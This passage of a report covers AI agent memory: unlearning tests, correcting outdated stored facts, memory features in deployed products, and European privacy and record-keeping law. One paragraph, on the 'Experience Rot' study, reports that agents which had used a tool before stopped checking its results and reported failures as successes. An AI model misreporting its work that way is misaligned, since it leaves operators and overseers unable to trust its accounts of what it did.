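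The researchers use "backflow" to mean the return of a fact from one part of the agent to the other. They also ran a membership test, which uses the model's probabilities to try to tell whether a given item was in its data. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The test scored 0.62 after deletion from the store, 0.58 after retraining and 0.55 after both, so combining deletion and retraining left the fewest traces. The accuracy figures come from exam questions, which a medical model can often answer from general knowledge. The same model scored 78.4% on MedQA with no memory. A private fact such as the supplier's debt would be much harder to answer without a source, so these figures probably overstate how often such a fact would come back.

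Invented facts avoid this problem. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, used 4,000 questions about 200 fictional authors. They applied three unlearning methods to two models with 8 billion weights that had learned the answers, to make them forget ten of the authors. They then gave each model a Mem0 memory, a search tool or both. The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores, out of 100, for how many words its answers share with the correct ones. The first figure in each cell is for the forgotten authors, where a low score is better, and the second is for the others.

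| Unlearning method | Model alone | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 / 43.4 | – | – | – |
| Gradient difference | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
| KL minimization | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| Negative preference optimization | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

KL minimization looked best at forgetting in tests of the model alone and worst in tests of the complete agent. A company that tested only the model could therefore choose a poor unlearning method.

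Lin and colleagues also conclude that memory restores access to the forgotten facts, but their evidence is weak. They state in one part of the paper that the memory and the search tool contained no record of the forgotten authors, but in another they describe a search collection covering all 200. If neither had such a record, the facts cannot have come from them. Reading about other authors may instead have helped the model phrase its answers more like the correct ones. The complete agent with KL minimization used the search tool for only 0.5% of the questions about forgotten authors, yet it scored nearly 7 points higher than with memory alone, so the score can evidently change for reasons unrelated to finding a fact. The low scores with search alone do not show successful forgetting either, because Qwen3-8B often returned nothing.

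Weight unlearning was imprecise in both sets of experiments. On Llama-3.1-8B, negative preference optimization cut the score for the authors the model was meant to forget from 49.8 to 27.0, but it also cut the score for the other authors from 50.2 to 34.4. Gradient difference lowered the score for the other authors only slightly, to 48.7, but left the score for the authors to be forgotten at 43.5. In one of Wang and colleagues' medical tests, negative preference optimization reduced accuracy on general questions to 41.7%. Their own retraining method avoided this kind of damage, but none of these methods guarantees that the information is gone. All the models here have about 8 billion weights, so the figures may not hold for frontier models.

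Because of these difficulties, some developers keep removable data out of the main model from the start. In SILO, an early example from 2023, Min, Gururangan and colleagues trained a model on public-domain and permissively licensed text, and put copyrighted material in a store that the model consulted as it wrote. If a publisher objected, the operator could delete its texts from the store. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, divides the weights instead. Each data owner trains a separate module, and an operator can run the model without any one module. This lets an organization withdraw all its data, but is too coarse to remove one credit report. Neither method removes text that the model has already written from the data.

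### Correction of a fact that has changed

The supplier did once owe the money, so the company needs a correction. On BEMULA, systems handled replacements better than any other kind of request. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. But the old value usually remained in memory, and no system resisted more than 30.5% of attempts to extract it.

Keeping both versions of a fact can also cause errors in ordinary answers. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) put a current fact in the prompt together with either an unrelated memory or an outdated version of the fact. With the unrelated memory, Qwen2.5 answered all 74 questions correctly. With the outdated version, it answered only 33 correctly, and all 41 errors repeated the old fact, although the prompt made clear which statement was newer. Qwen3's accuracy fell much less, from 100% to 87.8%.

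The test may be harder than the supplier case because the model's training supports the old answer. In the paper's example, the "current" fact is that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the "outdated" fact, which is true, is that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote it. Training would not support the old answer about a private debt, though it could if newspapers had reported the debt but not the payment.

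With a long-context design, the credit report and the bank's letter are always in the prompt together, so the model has to work out which is right. A retrieval design can remove the old version before the model reads it, if the system can identify it. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) compared the two approaches on four sets of questions about changing software. When the model had to answer, it gave the outdated value 15–40% of the time with plain retrieval, and 0–3% of the time when a fixed rule first removed replaced values from the store. When similarity was used to decide which values had been replaced, the model gave outdated answers 25–60% of the time, even when it could decline to answer.

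A fixed rule probably suits software settings, which have exact names, better than letters and credit reports, which can describe the same debt in different words. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a method in which a model compares each new statement with the five most similar entries in the store and can rewrite or delete them. With glm-4.6 as the model, 98.0% of the final answers were right, and the store lost every version of only 1.3% of the facts. But when new statements used a short form of a name, the search often failed to find the old entry under the full name, so the old entry stayed in the store and accuracy fell to 81.3%. In the same way, a letter that calls the supplier by its initials might fail to correct the credit report.

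*LEDGER* (2026) gives the model less control over corrections. The model only proposes facts, and fixed rules decide which value to use, based on a ranking of how far to trust each source. This makes corrections easier to audit, since anyone can check the rules. A proposed fact must contain a value that appears in its source. When someone deletes a fact, the system removes the matching parts of the raw conversation and blocks their source from creating the fact again. However, the system dates a fact from when someone stated it, not from when it became true. If the company uploaded the old credit report after the bank's letter, the debt would look newer, and the result would depend on whether the bank ranked higher as a source.

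An agent can make a wrong decision even when its memory store is correct. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) examined 55 difficult cases in which a memory system had given the agent the latest value. The agent acted on that value in only 30 of them, and better retrieval hardly helped. In tasks that required several facts, an agent with a clean, full transcript also ignored up to half of the facts it had been given. The experiment was small, but it suggests that neither design can be judged by its stored text alone.

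An agent with old information can do worse than one with no memory. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models with tools that changed without notice. Agents that had used a tool successfully stopped checking its results, so they reported failures as successes. When the documentation was incomplete, they did worse than agents with no experience of the tool. Labeling the tool's version or pointing the agent to the documentation did not reliably fix this. Checking the stored result did, though it took more calls to the model. Most of these remedies were tested only with the past experience in the conversation, so it is less clear how well they would work with an external store.

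Comparing an agent's results with and without a stored memory is fair only if the agent can get the right answer from another source. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) meets this condition with tasks such as booking a room, in which a calendar always shows the correct room and only the stored memory varies. An agent that does worse with the memory than without it must have trusted the memory over the calendar. The company could run the same test by giving the assistant the bank's current records, with and without the old note about the debt.

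That note may be harder to correct than the credit report. Suppose it is an instruction not to renew while the debt is unpaid, with a link to the report as its source. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) studied such notes, using six memories and a limit on how many the model could check. A newer record had withdrawn the evidence behind one note, but the models often relied on the note without following its link to that evidence, which still worked. Rules specifying which memories to check restored accurate decisions. A provenance record would let the company's auditor see that the note was out of date, but the assistant would benefit only if something made it check.

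## Deployed memory products and legal duties

Whether anyone finds a note like that depends partly on the product. The companies' documentation is reasonably reliable about which functions exist, but not about how well they work.

### Anthropic's memory files

Anthropic sells Claude Managed Agents, a service that lets developers run AI agents without building all the surrounding software. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* announces a public beta of memory for these agents, stored as ordinary files. Claude reads and writes these files with the same commands it uses for other files. Developers can export them, edit them through an API, and give different agents different access rights. For example, a company could make its general notes read-only and let agents write only to the notes about individual users.

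A log records every change and which agent and session each memory came from. Developers can go back to an earlier version or redact content from the history. If the supplier assistant used this product, an administrator could open the note about unresolved debts, see which session produced it, and look in that session's record for the credit report. For the operator, the product therefore passes the inspection test for stored notes and the editing test for any single note.

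The change log records where a note came from, but not which later answers used it. Claude opens its memory with ordinary file commands, so the session records should show when it read the note, if the company keeps them. To learn whether the note changed the advice, the company would still have to remove it and run the assistant again, which old versions of the files make easier to set up. The announcement mentions no function for finding other notes derived from a redacted one, so the developer would have to trace those.

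All these powers belong to the developer. The purchasing manager sees the notes only if the developer builds a way to show them, and an outside auditor sees only what the company exports. The auditor would want to know whether the company had redacted anything before the export. A useful log would keep the date and author of each redaction after the content was removed.

Anthropic has since added "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns, and reorganizes the memories (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). A note rewritten this way may combine material from many sessions. If the log records only the process that rewrote the note, the administrator has to go back at least one more step to reach the credit report.

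### ChatGPT's memory

ChatGPT's memory is built for the person who uses it. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026), quoting OpenAI's help pages, reports that a user can read a list of saved memories and a summary of remembered information. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats without creating an entry that the user can review, so a passing remark about a new job may come up weeks later without appearing on the list. ChatGPT therefore only partly meets the inspection test, even for the user.

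Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it. A saved memory can apparently remain indefinitely unless the user deletes it too. According to OpenAI passages quoted in Rojas's article, the company may keep logs of saved memories for up to 30 days after the user deletes them. The same limit applies to information remembered from past chats after the user turns that feature off. According to the article's headline, the memory summary itself survives for 30 days, but the quoted passages set no such limit.

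Conversely, the option to "delete and turn off memory" removes the remembered information in the summary but leaves the chats. If the user turns memory on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats, including archived ones. To remove a fact completely, OpenAI tells users to delete it from past chats, archived chats, files and the memory summary, and to disconnect any app that contains it. In effect, the user has to find everything that contains the fact or was derived from it by hand, without a list showing where each item came from.

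Rojas describes the summary as a short profile that the model reads before every reply. That makes it closer to a small long-context design than to retrieval. Because the model always reads the whole profile, auditors cannot use logs to rule out any item in it as an influence on a particular reply.

### Microsoft's recommended design

Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?*, posted in October 2026, sets out a design for businesses that build their own agents. It advises software architects and does not describe a finished product. In this design, an agent cannot save its own output directly. It proposes a fact, and a separate layer of software checks the fact's source, sensitivity and purpose before determining whether to store it and for how long.

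In the worked example, an engineering lead tells an assistant that a project called Atlas is due on December 15. The date in the project database later changes to November 18. An assistant that had stored the first date would format its answer well but give the wrong date. In Microsoft's design, the assistant remembers how the lead likes summaries written but has another agent look up the date each time. Similarly, an assistant built this way would remember the manager's preferred format but ask the bank or the accounts department about the supplier's debt.

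Microsoft's scheme for tracing agents has separate log entries for creating, searching, updating and deleting memories. The search entries record when the agent consulted the store, which a log of changes would miss. Deletion also goes further than in the other two products. The memory service removes the entry from the search index, deletes it, extends the deletion to derived copies, and checks the result. If deletion fails, the service tries again, leaves a marker in place of the record, and alerts someone.

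The table lists what each of the three products offers. None of their documentation establishes whether a stored item changed an answer, so the attribution test remains unresolved for all three.

| | Person using the assistant | Operator | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents | Sees and edits what the developer chooses to offer | Reads notes and their history; edits, restores and redacts | Depends on the operator's export |
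| ChatGPT, personal account | Reads saved memories but not everything drawn from past chats; deletes in several places | OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days | Depends on the user or OpenAI |
| Microsoft's design | May see the source and date of a stored value | Traces writes and searches; deletes derived copies | Depends on the operator's traces |

### Two notes that went unnoticed

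A readable memory file helps only if someone reads it. Illingworth (2026) gives an example in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*. He had told an AI tool that collected reading for his work on AI and education to bring only peer-reviewed sources. Much of the useful material in his field later began to appear as preprints and company white papers, but the instruction stayed near the top of his memory file, and the tool left those papers out for months.

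The tool never showed an error, because it was doing what he had asked. Colleagues kept emailing him papers that it should have found, and he eventually read the file. Illingworth recommends asking a tool to state its rules in its own words, but he adds that this would not have exposed this line. The case rests on one person's account, and he did not measure how many papers he missed. It still shows why reviewing the tool's output would have failed, since everything it delivered was sound and the problem was what it left out, like the bank's letter in the supplier case.

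Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) documents the other case, which arose while testing Claude on the video game *Pokémon Red*. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心 describes the experiments in detail in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026). Claude had to cross a mountain from west to east and used a building near the entrance as a landmark. It wrongly noted that the building was on the east side, concluded that it had already crossed, and recorded the mountain as done. It then fell back down a one-way ledge three times. Because of the note, it misread its failures, deciding after one fall that it had walked too far west. It never reached the next city.

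The researchers then ran the dreaming process on the same folder. Claude compared its notes with the records of the earlier sessions, found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected note it crossed the mountain and reached the city. This is a single example, and its session records were accurate. The correction was possible only because Anthropic had kept those records. A company that kept only the assistant's notes would have had nothing to check them against.

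### Whether stored notes stay reviewable

The same report compares the notes two models had kept after about 10,000 steps in the game. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge, the game's measure of progress. The much newer Claude Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus one overview file, and had won four badges.

Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, item and character it encountered, and the files went out of date as the game moved on. Around the 10,000th step, it began its fourth set of "main" folders. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files and deleted nine without making a move. Fable 5 left out anything the screen already showed, such as its money and position. It wrote down plans, routes and rules that it would otherwise have had to work out again.

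At one minute per file, a person would need almost seven hours to review the first collection and ten minutes to review the second. But nobody asked people to review either one, and the number of files is a poor guide to their length or accuracy. The two models also differed greatly in ability, so the comparison does not show that shorter notes caused the better play. It does show that a memory made of readable files can still be too large and disorganized to review.

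A short collection can also contain doubtful rules. After seven failed attempts to catch a common Pokémon, Fable 5 changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded, then recorded a rule to do this whenever three or more attempts failed. The success may have been luck, but a reviewer could read the rule and its evidence together. 机器之心 reports a general move toward recording rules with their evidence. In a separate test on database questions, Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses, while most of Opus 5's entries gave a rule and how the model had confirmed it.

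Notes also grow when an agent is told to organize a whole collection of documents. In one legal task, Claude wrote 203 kilobytes of linked pages about ten documents that totaled 115 kilobytes, so a reviewer could have read the originals faster. In another, several agents wrote contract terms into one shared table and overwrote each other's entries. The legal brief based on that table covered only 41 of the 57 facts the graders were looking for. Coverage improved when the instructions gave each contract its own page, written by one agent and quoting the clauses word for word. This arrangement would also help an auditor, who could compare each page with one contract.

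One safeguard is to limit what the model reads automatically. At the start of a session, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file and uses them as an index to the other memory files. That is at most about 4,000 English words, or 15 minutes of reading. An operator could check this part regularly, because any mistake in it is loaded into every session, and check the other files only when something goes wrong.

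Anthropic and Microsoft disagree about who should decide what an agent remembers. When Anthropic told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only their failures, both lost most of the benefit of having a memory. Anthropic now gives its leading models brief guidance and lets them decide what to record, whereas Microsoft wants a separate layer to approve every entry. The experiment is some evidence against rigid rules, but it tested a rule about which lessons to keep. Requiring every note to name its source, or banning health information from notes, might reduce the benefit of memory much less, though neither company reports having tested such a rule.

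### Access, correction and erasure

European law makes some of these functions legal duties. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, so it does not cover a company's debts. But if the credit report also says that the supplier's owner guaranteed the loan with her house, she could ask the purchasing company what it holds about her, have errors corrected and, in many circumstances, have the information erased.

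In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (2026), Loomba and Leong of the US law firm ZwillGen distinguish what an application saves from what a model learned in training. Saved information typically sits in searchable storage, so the law may treat it like an ordinary database, with duties of access, correction and deletion. These duties are harder to apply to the model's weights. On this reasoning, they cover the folder of documents behind a long-context design as much as a retrieval store.

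Notes that an assistant writes for itself can fall under the same rules. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who likes sponge cake. A memory system that infers too much might record that the user is no longer allergic. Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal information to be accurate, and Article 16 gives people a right to have it corrected. California's privacy law goes further by expressly counting inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information. A note calling the supplier's owner a poor credit risk could therefore need correction even if every document behind it was accurate.

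France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has considered how these duties apply to agents. In 2026, it and CIANum, the country's AI and digital council, jointly published *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles*, which the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright dates to July 20. The note distinguishes an agent's context, which holds the instructions and exchanges for one process and disappears when the process ends, from its memory, which persists. This is nearly the distinction between the context window and the store.

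On that description, a long-context design with no saved memory leaves little to erase or inspect. In practice, providers' caches and the operator's logs can outlast the process, as OpenAI's cache settings illustrate, so a company cannot assume the context is gone when the answer appears.

The duty to use no more personal data than necessary is harder to meet with long context. CIANum gives the example of an agent with access to a person's email, calendar and documents, which may consult far more than the request requires. The supplier assistant with 200 documents in its prompt processes information about everyone named in them every time the manager asks a question. Retrieval sends the model only five passages. The company still has to justify keeping the other passages in the store, but it can more easily argue that each answer used only the data it needed.

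A user who deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with an agent that has persistent memory may have no way to confirm that the agent's memories no longer contain it. When several agents have separate memories, outdated or contradictory information can spread between them. A person may not know which agent collected a fact about them, where it went, or which company to ask. Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, has also issued guidelines on agents and personal data, and ECIJA's *AI agents and the processing of personal data* (2026) lists memory among the issues they raise.

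Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made entirely by machine when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The European Court of Justice applied it in 2023 to SCHUFA, a German company that produces credit scores. CIANum concludes from that case that human involvement must be real and must influence the outcome, so a routine click on "approve" is not enough. If the supplier were a sole trader and the manager simply passed on the assistant's advice, the company might be in breach of Article 22. The software firm Unless argues in *What your agent remembers, and for how long* (2026) that someone who cannot see what an agent remembered cannot properly judge what it concluded.

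The French note recommends that users be able to trace, for each task, the personal data involved, the agents and outside services that took part, and the order of their exchanges. It also recommends separate memories for each agent, with size limits and automatic expiry. As Unless points out, the note is exploratory and creates no new obligations, though the GDPR already applies to agents in full.

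### Record-keeping under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives organizations a reason to keep more records. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organizations using such systems to keep the logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, sets a different rule. High-risk uses include judging a person's creditworthiness and choosing among job applicants. Advising on whether to renew a contract with a company would probably not count as high-risk.

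The Act specifies little about what most of these logs must contain. They must help identify risks and monitor how the system works, but no article requires a record of every passage a model read. The rules are more specific for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces, whose logs must include the database searched and the input that led to a match. That is close to the retrieval record an auditor would want for the supplier advice, although it omits entries that almost matched.

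As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for many systems. CIANum, writing in July 2026, expects the Act to apply in full in 2027. It adds that the Act covers agents but has no special rules for them.

### The conflict between audit records and erasure

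Suppose the assistant gives its advice in March, the supplier's owner asks for erasure in May, and the auditor arrives in June. The auditor needs the credit report as the assistant read it in order to reconstruct the advice. But the company may have to remove the owner's details from the report, the store, the assistant's notes, and the log of the March session, as well as from any other copy that would help the auditor.

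Kumiho, a versioned memory system described by Nguyen and colleagues, keeps revisions permanently. Normal searches no longer find an outdated entry, but the system still returns it if someone explicitly asks for it, so the owner's details remain stored.

Kumiho's approach resembles the restriction of processing under Article 18 of the GDPR. In certain cases, such as while a company checks a disputed fact or when a person needs the data for a legal claim, that person can require the company to store their data but do little else with it. Hiding an old entry from the assistant could be a reasonable way to carry out a restriction if the company also limits who can retrieve the entry, but it does not amount to erasure. Gradually blurring old memories does not amount to erasure either, and Nguyen and colleagues class it as forgetting, which they distinguish from deletion.

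A court can also order a company to keep data it has promised to delete. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted the logs as evidence. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally removes within 30 days. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and kept the data in a separate system with restricted access. Its duty to preserve new chats ended that September.

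Article 17 of the GDPR allows a company to refuse erasure when EU or national law requires it to keep the data, or when it needs the data for legal claims. An order from an American court does not fit the first exception, so a company in OpenAI's position would have to rely on the second or find another basis. The case also shows that a preserved chat log is not necessarily useful for an audit. It records what the user and the model wrote, but without the memory summary from that day, an auditor could not tell what else the model had read.

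A company could combine several proposals to reduce the conflict. One is to remove the content but keep a record of events. Anthropic lets developers redact a memory's history, and Microsoft suggests leaving a marker when deletion fails. After such a redaction, the auditor might learn that the assistant read document 60 on March 3 and that someone erased it in May, but not what the document contained. This is simpler in both designs if the log refers to documents by number instead of copying their text, because deleting a document then leaves only its number in the log. A log that copies whole prompts is worse for long context, because the company would have to search 800,000 tokens for the owner's name for each question anyone had asked.

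Another proposal is to replace names with codes before the model reads them. The company Unless does this when it calls outside models, and says that a code becomes meaningless once the value behind it is deleted. A log with these codes could therefore be kept after an erasure. But the company calls the method a best effort, not anonymization, because software has to detect the names first. A log could also identify the owner without naming her, for instance by mentioning the one supplier in town whose proprietor pledged her house.

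The GDPR normally gives a company a month to respond to a request, which is long enough to rerun the March advice without the credit report and record how much the answer changed. The company could then erase the report and keep the score, which contains nothing about the owner. It should take legal advice before rerunning the advice, since the experiment itself uses her data and the law does not allow undue delay. Replay is compatible with erasure because it needs everything the assistant read except the document being erased.

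Different expiry dates can handle much of the rest. The assistant's working memory might last a few weeks and a restricted audit log six months, with no route from the log back into the memory. The company Unless limits its customers' retention periods to 365 days, recommends that derived copies expire with the original, and keeps database backups on a 35-day cycle. A deleted record may therefore survive in a backup for some weeks, and an operator who restores a backup has to repeat any deletions made since it was taken.

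The French note calls for both detailed traces and automatic expiry but does not specify how long the traces should be kept. According to CIANum, the European Data Protection Board and the Commission are drafting guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact, and expect to publish them by the end of 2026.
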